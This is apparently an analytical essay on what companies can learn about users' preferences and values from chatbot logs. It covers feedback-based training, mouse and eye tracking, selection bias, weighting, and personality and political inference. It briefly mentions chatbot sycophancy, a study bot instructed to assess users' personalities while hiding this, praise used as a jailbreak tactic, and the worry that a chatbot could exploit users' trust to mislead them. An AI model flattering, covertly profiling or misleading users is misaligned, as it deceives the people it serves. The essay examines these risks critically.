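
Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but the lowest of the three training methods on the long ones. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. The pattern was similar with LMSYS data, except that the complaints didn't help Mistral on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. For example, a model that learns from Denise's "shorter" to cut every letter may also cut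 one for someone who asked for five paragraphs.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026) replied that the scoring is at fault. They had models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's feedback. A larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a smaller model did so in 53% with it and 26% without. They then had a strong language model judge which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. The judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour changes in style over changes in substance.

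This is a good reason to doubt automatic scoring, but the reply by Don-Yehiya and colleagues relied on it too. They used a language model to decide whether each complaint had been resolved, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on artificial examples). They also only revised answers and did not train a model, so they haven't shown that Liu and colleagues' training would have succeeded under better scoring.

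Before the experiment, the researchers used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request. It classified only 47.9% that way, which is their most useful finding for the slide about shorter answers. As an example of feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone, they describe a user who gets a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A company that pools all such corrections would treat many personal preferences as general ones.

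### The premise behind learning from corrections

One answer is to keep each user's corrections separate. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this, and they state the assumption that most work on implicit feedback takes for granted. Slightly simplified, it is:

E[ R(new reply) − R(old reply) | the user's message is feedback ] > 0

R is how satisfied this user would be with a reply to the original request. Nobody can observe it directly. E means the average over many occasions, and the part after the bar restricts the average to messages that contain feedback. In words, a user's correction on average moves the next reply towards one the user likes better. The formula can hold even if Denise dislikes the shorter letter, as long as her corrections usually help.

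Wang and colleagues acknowledge many exceptions. The model may misunderstand the correction, or the user may be moving on to the next part of the task. The user's goal can change halfway through, and later messages may add a requirement unrelated to any lasting preference. People may also want different things for different tasks, or be inconsistent from one conversation to the next, in which case averaging can cancel out their preferences or pick up something else. A user may also prefer a reply for bad reasons, such as unjustified confidence, unsafe content or sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this sacrifices accuracy or their interests).

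UPSHIFT changes the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes as it writes. For each past conversation, it subtracts the state during the first reply from the state during a reply that followed feedback. It averages these differences over all of one user's conversations, scales the average, and adds it to the model's state when the model answers that user's next question. If Denise often asks for brevity, this should make the model's answers to her shorter without anyone writing down that she prefers them that way.

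In the test, a language model played 40 simulated users, each based on a real person's public LinkedIn profile, and held 60 conversations per user with the chatbot. A different model, given the same profile, judged the results. On new topics, the adjusted replies beat the unadjusted ones by about 240 to 250 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which would normally mean winning about four comparisons in five. A user's own adjustment also worked better than one taken from somebody else. So the method can recover a consistent pattern from corrections. But the profiles contained no information about how these people like their answers, so the language models had to supply the preferences as well as judge the results, and whether the premise holds for real users remains open.

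### Behaviour at the screen

A user might read a reply to the end, or give up after two lines, without writing anything about it. Chang and colleagues tested whether such behaviour reveals what people like. They hired 59 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to ask chatbots about topics they chose. In about half of the 1,336 tasks, the worker saw two replies side by side and said which was better. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking. The workers had consented, and the researchers kept no video.

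A program using only the text of the replies predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the reply they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse data was more useful overall, especially for long replies, which people had to scroll through. The eye data was more useful for short replies, which they could read without touching the mouse.

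The improvement is probably real but somewhat smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing, and this tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. In addition, just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks. More than a third of the predictions were wrong with or without the selection, perhaps because people also linger over replies that confuse them.

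Still, the predictions were good enough to train on. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models to favour the replies each predictor had picked, and had another model score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions based on the text alone raised the score by 0.12, and adding mouse data, but not eye data, to the predictor brought the gain to 0.35. Training on the workers' actual choices raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's confidence scores, which let the training concentrate on the clearer cases.

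Companies could already collect mouse movements from ordinary users, because this doesn't require a webcam. Chang and colleagues warn that their research might encourage companies to do so without consent. Denise knows that she wrote "shorter", but she probably wouldn't think of her scrolling as an opinion.

### Values inferred from whole conversations

A value is supposed to last, so one message is rarely enough to identify it. Researchers have therefore tried using whole conversations. Clio is sometimes relevant here, but only as a tool, since its published results concern topics and tasks. It could group Denise's chat with others about housing without recording whether she thinks rent caps are fair. Tamkin and colleagues warn that its summaries can miss sarcasm and that it cannot establish what a user intends.

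Anthropic later used the same methods to look for values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. Its best-known result, a catalogue of 3,307 values, describes the chatbot rather than its users. The catalogue includes values that Claude only implied, so if Claude suggests that someone in an unsuitable job use the job to learn new skills, the label might be "professional growth".

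They also listed 2,483 values for the users, but under a stricter rule that protected privacy by counting only what people stated directly. Someone who says that a family reunion should strengthen family bonds gets the label "family bonds". If the same person mentions that a campsite is cheaper than a resort, the researchers don't infer a concern for poorer relatives. Denise's remark that a rent cap is common sense would probably count, since it directly states a belief.

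Under this rule, 45.1% of the conversations contained at least one user value. In another part of the study, a model classified how Claude had responded to users' values and found such values in 64.3% of conversations. The difference may come from the instructions, which apparently limited only the first count to explicit statements. Either way, the share of users who seem to express a value depends heavily on how the researchers word the question to the model.

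The most common user value was "authenticity", found in 3.8% of conversations, followed by "efficiency" and "clarity". "Authenticity" came up most in writing marketing material, fiction and job applications, so many of these users may have wanted their text to sound genuine rather than been expressing what they care about in life. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8% of the time, but this doesn't test whether the users hold those values outside the conversation. Huang and colleagues say that conversations alone can't fully determine anyone's underlying values.

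Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared a model's inferences with what users said about themselves. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. A model then used the chats to predict their answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, and its predictions agreed moderately with the answers they gave. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued making their own choices and to underestimate how much they valued tradition, perhaps because they rarely mentioned customs they took for granted. The comparison leaves open the construct validity of both measures, meaning how well each captures the values it is said to measure. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues worry that a chatbot could use that impression to mislead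 people.

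## Whose views the logs contain

Suppose a company's software correctly identifies users' views in every chat, and 54% of the users who mentioned rent caps were in favour. That figure covers only people who use the app, brought up the subject and let the company keep their chats. If the company announces that 54% of the public wants rent caps, it risks selection bias, which is error caused by differences between the people in the data and the people the claim is about.

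### Who is missing at each stage

People who choose one chatbot can differ a lot from people who choose another. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, but 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but OpenAI's researchers think that different users partly explain the gap. In a survey of Claude users described in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and few were drivers, cooks or builders.

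Some users also contribute far more than others. People under 26 sent nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages. If a company samples messages at random, someone who sends a thousand has a thousand times the influence of someone who sends one, so the sample mostly reflects the opinions of the heaviest users. OpenAI's researchers limited this in one of their samples by taking at most six messages from each person.

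The logs also depend on which subjects people choose to raise. Denise's view of rent caps is in them because her rent had just gone up. A tenant whose rent is stable may agree with her and a landlord may not, but neither has much reason to discuss it with a chatbot. The subjects people raise also vary with the date. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A company that studies only one week of logs may mistake that week's worries for lasting ones.

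Few users ever rate a reply, so a company that relies on ratings leaves most of them out. Other users are missing because they have opted out. OpenAI's sample excluded these users, along with banned accounts and customers on business and education plans. People who opt out presumably care more than most about privacy. If so, a company that relied on the remaining chats would underestimate how much its users care about privacy.

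Outside researchers usually work with public or donated chats, which also have gaps. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that WildChat over-represents heavy users and contains no demographic data. The paper's own chats came only from people who had held at least 50 conversations with an AI and were willing to donate them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes the public collections as skewed towards casual use. Both descriptions can be true, because a small number of very active people can fill a collection with casual chats.

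### How a small imbalance causes a large error

It would be natural to hope that a million users are enough to drown out such problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows why they often aren't:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average answer in the data minus the average in the whole population. The share of the population in the data is f. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers vary, and it is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. The correlation ρ is measured across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data. If supporters and opponents of rent caps are equally likely to be in the logs, ρ and the error are both zero.

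The derivation assigns each member of the population a 1 if they are in the data and a 0 if they aren't. The error then equals the covariance between that number and the answer, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of these ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term. The formula holds regardless of how people got into the data.

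Suppose a company has one million users in a country of 260 million adults, exactly half of whom favour rent caps. Let ρ be 0.005, which most people would call no correlation.

- f = 1 / 260, so (1 − f) / f = 259
- √259 ≈ 16.1
- error ≈ 0.005 × 16.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The logs would show 54% in favour when the true figure is 50%. They would include 540,000 of the 130 million supporters (about 4.2 in every 1,000) and 460,000 of the 130 million opponents (about 3.5 in every 1,000), a difference that nobody at the company would notice.

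A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ / √n, which is 4 points when n is about 150. So on this question, the million users give an estimate roughly as accurate as one from 150 randomly chosen adults. An analyst who treated the million as a random sample would report a margin of error of a tenth of a point, but the estimate would be off by 4 points, forty times as much. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

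Adding users reduces the error, but slowly. With ten million users and the same correlation, the error would still be 1.25 points, about what we'd expect from a random sample of 1,600.

The value of 0.005 is only an illustration for a chatbot, but it is realistic for surveys. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in the unweighted answers to a large online election study in 2016, which means they were slightly less likely than other voters to be in the data. Meng could estimate this only because the actual election result was known. A company can't calculate ρ from its logs, because they contain no information about the people missing from them. The true value for rent caps could be smaller than 0.005 or many times larger.

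The error also depends on whom the claim is about. For a claim about only the company's own users, the formula gives an error of less than a tenth of a point if the company has the opinions of 90% of them and the correlation is the same. The company has far fewer of their opinions on rent caps. If one user in a hundred mentions the subject, f is 1% and the error is about 2.5 points, even for a claim about users alone. The correlation may well be higher too, because people with a grievance about rent are more likely to talk about it. These figures assume that the software records each opinion correctly, and mislabelled remarks would add further error.

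### Large surveys that got vaccination wrong

Researchers can rarely check opinion estimates against a reliable external count, but they could check estimates of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official number of adults who had received a first dose. By May 2021, a Carnegie Mellon survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An Axios and Ipsos poll with only about 1,000 responses a week was off by about 4 points.

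Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey estimated 70% when the actual figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April, when the gap was still growing, the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Their calculation includes every source of error, such as misreported vaccinations, so selection may not account for all of the error.

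Education was part of the reason, because people without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 points, even after adjustment. But the Census Bureau adjusted for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in the countryside also mattered, and neither large survey adjusted for these.

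The Axios-Ipsos poll did better mainly because of how it recruited people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people who had no internet at home. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one wave of the poll using only age and gender, roughly imitating the Facebook method, its estimate was still only 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time. A survey isn't more accurate just because it is small, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

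*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result from India. It compared a survey that typically sampled 25,000 Facebook users with one of about 2,700 people by the polling firm CVoter. The larger survey was wrong by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14.

A company could still use its logs to track trends if their bias stayed constant, but the American surveys give some reason to doubt that it would. The two large surveys overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it was rising, even though, unlike chat logs, they began with random invitations and asked everyone the same question.

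### The same worry in interviews and a survey

Anthropic has studied people's hopes and fears about AI by interviewing its own users and by surveying the public. Both studies asked people openly, but the interviews resemble chat logs because the participants were users of the product and answered in their own words.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited people to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Anthropic (2025) explained that a pop-up would appear for a week to users whose accounts were at least two weeks old. The company told users that it would publish its findings and use the answers to improve its models. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and improvised follow-ups. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and could list several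 concerns for one person.

The survey, Anthropic Public Record, took place at almost the same time. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the pollster YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, with quotas for age, gender, education and race in each state. The answers were then weighted to match census figures, so those from under-represented groups counted more.

| | Interviews with Claude users | Public Record survey |
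|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A pop-up in the product | YouGov's online panel |
| Question about fears | Could AI develop in ways contrary to your vision or values? | Which of these 20 harms concern you, and how much? |
| Who counts as worried about jobs | Anyone who raised jobs or the economy | Anyone who rated their worry about job loss at least 2 out of 5 |
| Share worried about jobs | 24.6% in North America | 64% in the United States |

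Much of the 39-point gap probably comes from how the questions were asked, so the gap alone doesn't show that Claude users are much more relaxed about their jobs than other people. The survey listed fears and counted even mild worry, while the interviews were open conversations. Someone who would never think of job loss in an open conversation can still recognise it on a list. Other fears were also several times as common in the survey, where 56% worried about people becoming unable to think without AI and 52% about misinformation, compared with 16.3% and 13.6% of interviewees worldwide.

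The order of the interview questions may have lowered the figure further. The interviewer first asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and brought up concerns only later, as things that might conflict with that vision. But unlike the survey's category, the interview's included inequality and low wages, which should have made the gap smaller. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) says that its measures depend on "what respondents happen to mention", and recommends checking them with surveys that ask directly. That applies at least as much to chat logs, so we can infer almost nothing from Denise's silence about AI and jobs about whether she worries about her own.

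Selection does matter, however. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all, even though both groups saw the same list and the same scale. AI use may calm people's fears, or less fearful people may be more willing to use it, but a chat log misses the more worried group either way.

As a rough estimate, if the interviewees were as worried as the YouGov respondents who use AI daily at work, asking users instead of the public would lower the figure from 64% to 54%, accounting for 10 of the 39 points. But people who accept an invitation from Claude may be keener on AI than those respondents, and many may use it mainly at home. To separate the causes, Anthropic could give its users the survey's list of harms, or give the same interview to YouGov's panel.

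The selection of users also distorts results on some questions more than others. About 6% of Americans used AI daily for both work and personal life. They were less worried than the public about every harm on the list, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, against 71% of all Americans. Their chats might therefore reflect the public's support for regulation fairly well but its fears poorly. A company couldn't tell from the chats alone which of these users' views matched the public's.

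The survey is an imperfect measure too. Meng describes YouGov's panel as "opt-in", meaning people volunteer to join it. The survey's margin of error of 0.6 points covers only chance, not any differences between panel members and the public that quotas and weights miss. Because the survey was online, it also couldn't reach people who avoid the internet. But unlike any collection of chat logs, it included people who don't use AI.

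### Weighting the logs

People usually reply that companies can correct their logs as pollsters correct their samples. Suppose people under 35 make up 70% of the users in the logs but only 30% of adults, and that 57% of the younger users and 47% of the older ones favour rent caps. The logs would then show 54% support (0.7 × 57 + 0.3 × 47). Weighting each age group by its share of the adult population gives 50% (0.3 × 57 + 0.7 × 47), which is the right answer in this example.

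Weighting by age removes the bias completely only if age explains all of it, meaning that older users think like older people who don't use the app. Weighting also makes a few older users stand for many people. Meng's formula for weighted data includes a penalty for such unequal weights, which in this example makes the error a third larger for any given correlation. The weights therefore reduce the error only if they remove more than a quarter of the correlation.

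Weighting chats by the wrong trait can make them less representative of the public's views. Heavy AI users already worry less about job loss than the public does. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, the heaviest users were also better educated than average, and worry about job loss was nearly 10 points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who had never studied beyond high school. If a company weighted heavy users' chats by education alone, it would give less weight to the educated, more worried users and so report even less worry. To correct for the difference between heavy users and the public, it would need to give more weight to people who don't use AI, but it has no chats from them.

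Calibration avoids this problem by using outside information about the answer itself. A company could ask the public and its users the same question in a survey, measure the difference, and adjust its logs accordingly. Bradley and colleagues report that since June 2021, one American polling project has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that their vaccination rate matches the official count. That removes the error for vaccination by design, but doesn't guarantee that the other answers are right. No official count exists for opinions about rent caps, so the company would need a good survey on that subject. It would then need the logs mainly for detail, such as the reasons people give. It also couldn't assume that the same adjustment works for another subject, as the figures on job loss and regulation show.

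### What weighting requires the company to know

To weight Denise's opinion of rent caps properly, a company would want to know her age, her income, how she votes and whether she rents. Some of this is in her chats, and the company could ask her for the rest. But the more it knows about her, the more harm it can do by misusing or losing that information.

OpenAI's researchers chose to limit what they knew about users. They had the country where each user registered and the age each user gave, grouped into bands of five to seven years. They estimated the shares of men and women from first names. For jobs and education, they used public information about some users, which they studied in a secure system that gave them only aggregated categories. This protects users but leaves fewer traits for weighting the sample. None of the traits they describe would show whether the sample had too many tenants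 or too few conservatives.

Software could guess the missing traits from what people write, as Anthropic did with its interviewees' occupations. This is intrusive and can be inaccurate. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers apparently use Claude for other things, so software that guessed people's jobs from their tasks would fail to identify most managers.

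Dividing the work on a survey can limit how much any one organisation knows. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how Facebook and Carnegie Mellon did this. The university collected the answers and sent Facebook only the identifiers of people who had completed the survey. Facebook used the demographic data it held to calculate a weight for each person and never received the answers. The survey still overestimated vaccination by 17 points.

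A chatbot company is in a different position because it already has the chats, which serve as the answers. It could keep the chats and personal details in separate systems, or let an outside body combine them. Anthropic did something similar when it linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their Claude sessions, using what it describes as privacy-preserving methods, but it excluded people with fewer than five sessions. Anthropic says it will combine answers from its December interviews with account information only in an anonymised way.

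Users who opt out are harder to account for. The company may know their ages and countries, and could give more weight to similar users who stayed in. But if people opted out because they distrust the company, users of the same age and country who stayed in are likely to trust it more. To learn what the users who opted out think, the company would have to ask them openly, and some would refuse to answer.

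## Whether a remark in a chat shows what a person values

Even if the company's logs represented the public perfectly and its software recorded every remark correctly, it could still be wrong about what people value. Denise wrote that a cap on rents is plain common sense. To conclude that she thinks housing matters more than profit, the company has to assume that she meant it, that she would say it again next month, and that it reflects a wider view and not just her reaction to one letter from her landlord.

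### Testing a measurement of something invisible

Nobody can observe Denise's values directly, so a company can only test indirectly the construct validity of a label for her, meaning how well it captures what it is supposed to measure. The tests are much like those for a genuine preference. They check whether the label agrees with other measures of the same thing, stays stable over time, and predicts what she later does.

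If the label "favours rent control" is valid, Denise should also express support for rent control on a questionnaire about housing. Her chats six months later should lead to the same label. She should also be more likely than other users to sign a petition for a rent cap or vote for a candidate who proposes one.

A label can pass one of these tests and still be wrong. Denise might exaggerate her public spirit both to the bot and on the questionnaire, and the label would then match her answers. People also fail to act on values they hold. In the month-long experiment that Yun and colleagues ran, one participant rated caring for nature at 5 out of 6, but the model rated it at 2 based on her chats. She conceded that the lower rating had some merit, because she cared about nature a lot but did little for it. Whether the model was wrong depends on whether a value is what people care about or what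 they act on.

When a model gives consistent estimates of someone's personality, its consistency can also easily be mistaken for stability in the person. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used language models to estimate the personalities of 555 American adults from transcripts of interviews in which they told human interviewers about recent experiences. When one model scored the same transcripts three times, its scores barely changed. But the models' estimates never correlated above 0.27 with people's own questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The questionnaire had only ten items, which may have lowered the correlations, but the model's scores still agreed much more closely with each other than with people's answers.

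### The case for not asking

In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), the social scientists Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest pointed out that people who know they are being studied may adjust their answers. This is a good argument for learning about people without telling them. The book collects examples of evidence that people leave behind without meaning to. A Chicago museum, for instance, had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks far more often than tiles elsewhere, which showed the exhibit's popularity without anyone having to question visitors.

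Denise's complaint has a similar advantage. She was not trying to impress a pollster, and she had a real rent increase in mind. She could also explain herself as fully as she liked, whereas a survey might have given her only a box to tick.

Some participants in Yun and colleagues' experiment found faults in their own questionnaire answers. One had misread several questions and realised it only when she saw how the model had answered them. Another said that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale. When the participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 5 of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better than the one based on their own answers. The model also sometimes made good use of scattered evidence. It used one man's strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school to infer that he cared about his country's stability, and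 gave him 5 out of 6, the same score he had given himself.

Chat logs avoid the effects of knowing about a study, but users still have an audience. Unlike a floor tile, the chatbot answered Denise, and people may adjust what they say to a sympathetic bot much as they would to a sympathetic person. Anyone who suspects that the company reads the chats may also hold back.

### What else a remark could mean

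A student who opposes rent control might ask a chatbot for the best arguments in its favour because her teacher assigned her that side in a debate. A supporter might make the same request before a council meeting. Their messages could be identical, so software that counts both as support for rent control would record the student's assigned position as her own.

Role-play causes a similar problem. Suppose Denise, a tenant, rehearses a difficult phone call by playing her landlord, and writes that tenants always find something to moan about. The log will then contain a contemptuous remark about tenants that she wrote in character.

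People also paste in words that aren't theirs. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users reviewed what a language model had inferred about them from their own chat histories. They rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate. This isn't an accuracy rate for such inferences in general, because participants had picked about half of the 215 themselves because they stood out, and software had chosen the rest for their sensitivity. One participant had pasted in an advertisement for a job they were applying for, and the model mistook a detail of the advertisement for a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the model described it as a habit.

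Some users are only testing what the chatbot will do. A man in Yun and colleagues' experiment enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot and provoking it, and the model rated the importance he placed on having power over others at 5 out of 6, while he had rated it 2. Whole collections of chats can have this problem. Liu and colleagues say that people used LMSYS mainly to evaluate chatbots, and that some of the praise in those chats was a jailbreaking tactic.

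A user may also echo the bot. Suppose the bot writes that a rent cap would keep families in their homes, and Denise replies, "Yes, it keeps families in their homes." She may believe it, or she may just be agreeable. If the bot had said that caps discourage people from building flats, she might have agreed with that too. The software would then attribute to her a concern that the bot had stated first, even if the exchange had no lasting effect on what she thinks.

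A user's silence on a topic is also hard to interpret, because no two users get the same questions. In a survey, someone who leaves a question blank has at least seen it. Yun and colleagues' model gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about national security because he never mentioned it, but he had given himself 5. It inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he'd had a cheap kebab for lunch.

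Even a sincere, unprompted remark can lead to too broad a conclusion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had scripted users tell AI assistants their views on a single topic, then asked the assistants to place each user on a political scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated four statements about one issue as a sign of the user's whole political identity. That may often be a reasonable guess, but someone who favours rent caps could be conservative about everything else.

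A company could reduce these errors by ignoring pasted text, drafting requests and role-play, and by counting only opinions that users state as their own without a prompt from the bot. Anthropic did some of this by counting only values that users stated directly. But a stricter filter discards more of the everyday conversation whose volume made chat logs attractive. Denise's rent cap remark would pass, but most people never write anything so clear about housing.

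### Impulse and considered preference

People can later regret things they sincerely said or did. This is a problem for revealed preferences in general, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate it with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

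Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item, such as a video, whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as the person's real ones. It decides whether to open the app, but it can stop watching only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Four quantities determine what happens:

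- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that the user watches another one regardless.
- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.

If the user opens the app at all, the average number of videos per session (T) and the average net benefit to the reflective self (S) are:

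T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the reflective self wanted and the second covers the extra ones. The extra videos make the session longer, but they take up the reflective self's time without benefiting it.

When v = 2 and W = 1, two feeds can look the same to the company, with an average of ten videos watched on each, but differ in how much the user gains. The first feed never hooks the impulsive self (p = 0) and holds the reflective self's interest well (q = 0.9), so the user gains 10. The second is less interesting (q = 5/6) but much harder to leave (p = 0.8). On average, the user watches six videos she wanted and four she didn't, and gains 6 − 4 = 2.

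If the company makes the less interesting feed even harder to leave, the average session grows to 12 videos when p reaches 6/7, but the user's gain falls to zero. Beyond that point the reflective self stops opening the app, so viewing drops to zero. A company that judged its success by session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. This happens even though in the model the company only wants to make users happy. Not every hook is harmful, since a video that is hard to resist may also be worth watching.

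In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap among 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, based on predictions of what that person would react to or linger over. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Then they asked the person about every post, in random order, including whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

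Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political posts less than those in the plain feed (by 0.18). The algorithm's political posts were also considerably angrier (by 0.75). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted.

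Asking people also had drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter posts by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. It contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and there were only about twenty posts per person to re-sort.

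Both works concern social media and apply only partly to chatbots. A companion bot that ends every message with a question might keep Denise up late much as a video feed would, and the heart she gave its joke records a moment's pleasure, like a heart on a post. But replying takes more effort than watching the next video, which gives the reflective self more chances to stop. When people want help with a task, a long session may just mean that the first answer was bad. The chatbot also writes for one reader, about a subject she has usually chosen, and doesn't have to pick from strangers' angry posts. Milli and colleagues' figures are therefore a reason to look for a gap between what chatbot users do and what they want, but they don't measure its size.

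Chat logs have one advantage over viewing records because users can describe the conflict in a chat. If Denise writes that she should have gone to bed an hour ago, the company has evidence about her reflective self that a count of her messages would not provide. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to an app is better evidence of satisfaction than staying on it, because the reflective self decides whether to return. This may not hold for a lonely person who opens a companion app on impulse.

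### Personality guesses checked against questionnaires

Most direct tests of what models can infer from conversation concern personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4. The participants then answered a 60-question test of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

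The researchers randomly varied the instructions for both the chatbot and the user. One bot had to assess the user's personality and "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them". Another had to get to know the user, and the third was a helpful assistant. Half the users had to chat as if they had just met someone, and half could use the bot as they would normally use ChatGPT. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the transcript. The table shows the average correlation between these estimates and the questionnaire scores across the five traits, with the lowest and highest trait correlations in brackets.

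| Bot's instruction | User told to have a conversation | User free to do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality secretly | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.59) | 0.45 (0.25 to 0.64) |
| Get to know the user | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.37) | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.32) |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.21) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |

Ordinary chat logs most resemble the bottom right-hand cell. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so 0.11 corresponds to about 1% of the differences between people and 0.45 to about 20%. A company that wanted more valid data would so have a reason to make its bot probe. Users wouldn't necessarily object, since they found the bot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them.

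The experiment used a model that is now old and only 15 messages per person, so a company with a current model and months of chats might do better. More text doesn't always help, though. Zhu and colleagues found that estimates improved when a model read about 1,000 words or word fragments instead of 100, but the correlations were no higher when it read the full interview.

An interviewer may not need to hide its purpose to assess personality well. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 2026) told 33 people the purpose of the study and had a chatbot discuss 20 set questions with them, such as how they had handled a recent mistake. Correlations with a 50-question personality test ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, similar to those for Peters and colleagues' secret assessor. These figures are rough because the sample was so small. The correlation for openness was 0.46, but the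 true value could plausibly lie between about 0.14 and 0.69.

### Politics and values

Personality differs from values. For example, two equally conscientious people can disagree about rent caps. Few studies have compared what a model infers about chatbot users' politics or values with what those users report.

The largest recent test of political inference used posts that people wrote for each other, not for a chatbot. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats. The people were 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their popularity in partisan forums. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.5 for random guessing. From a single text,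 GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each person, using only texts on nonpolitical subjects, the scores rose to 0.69 and 0.80.

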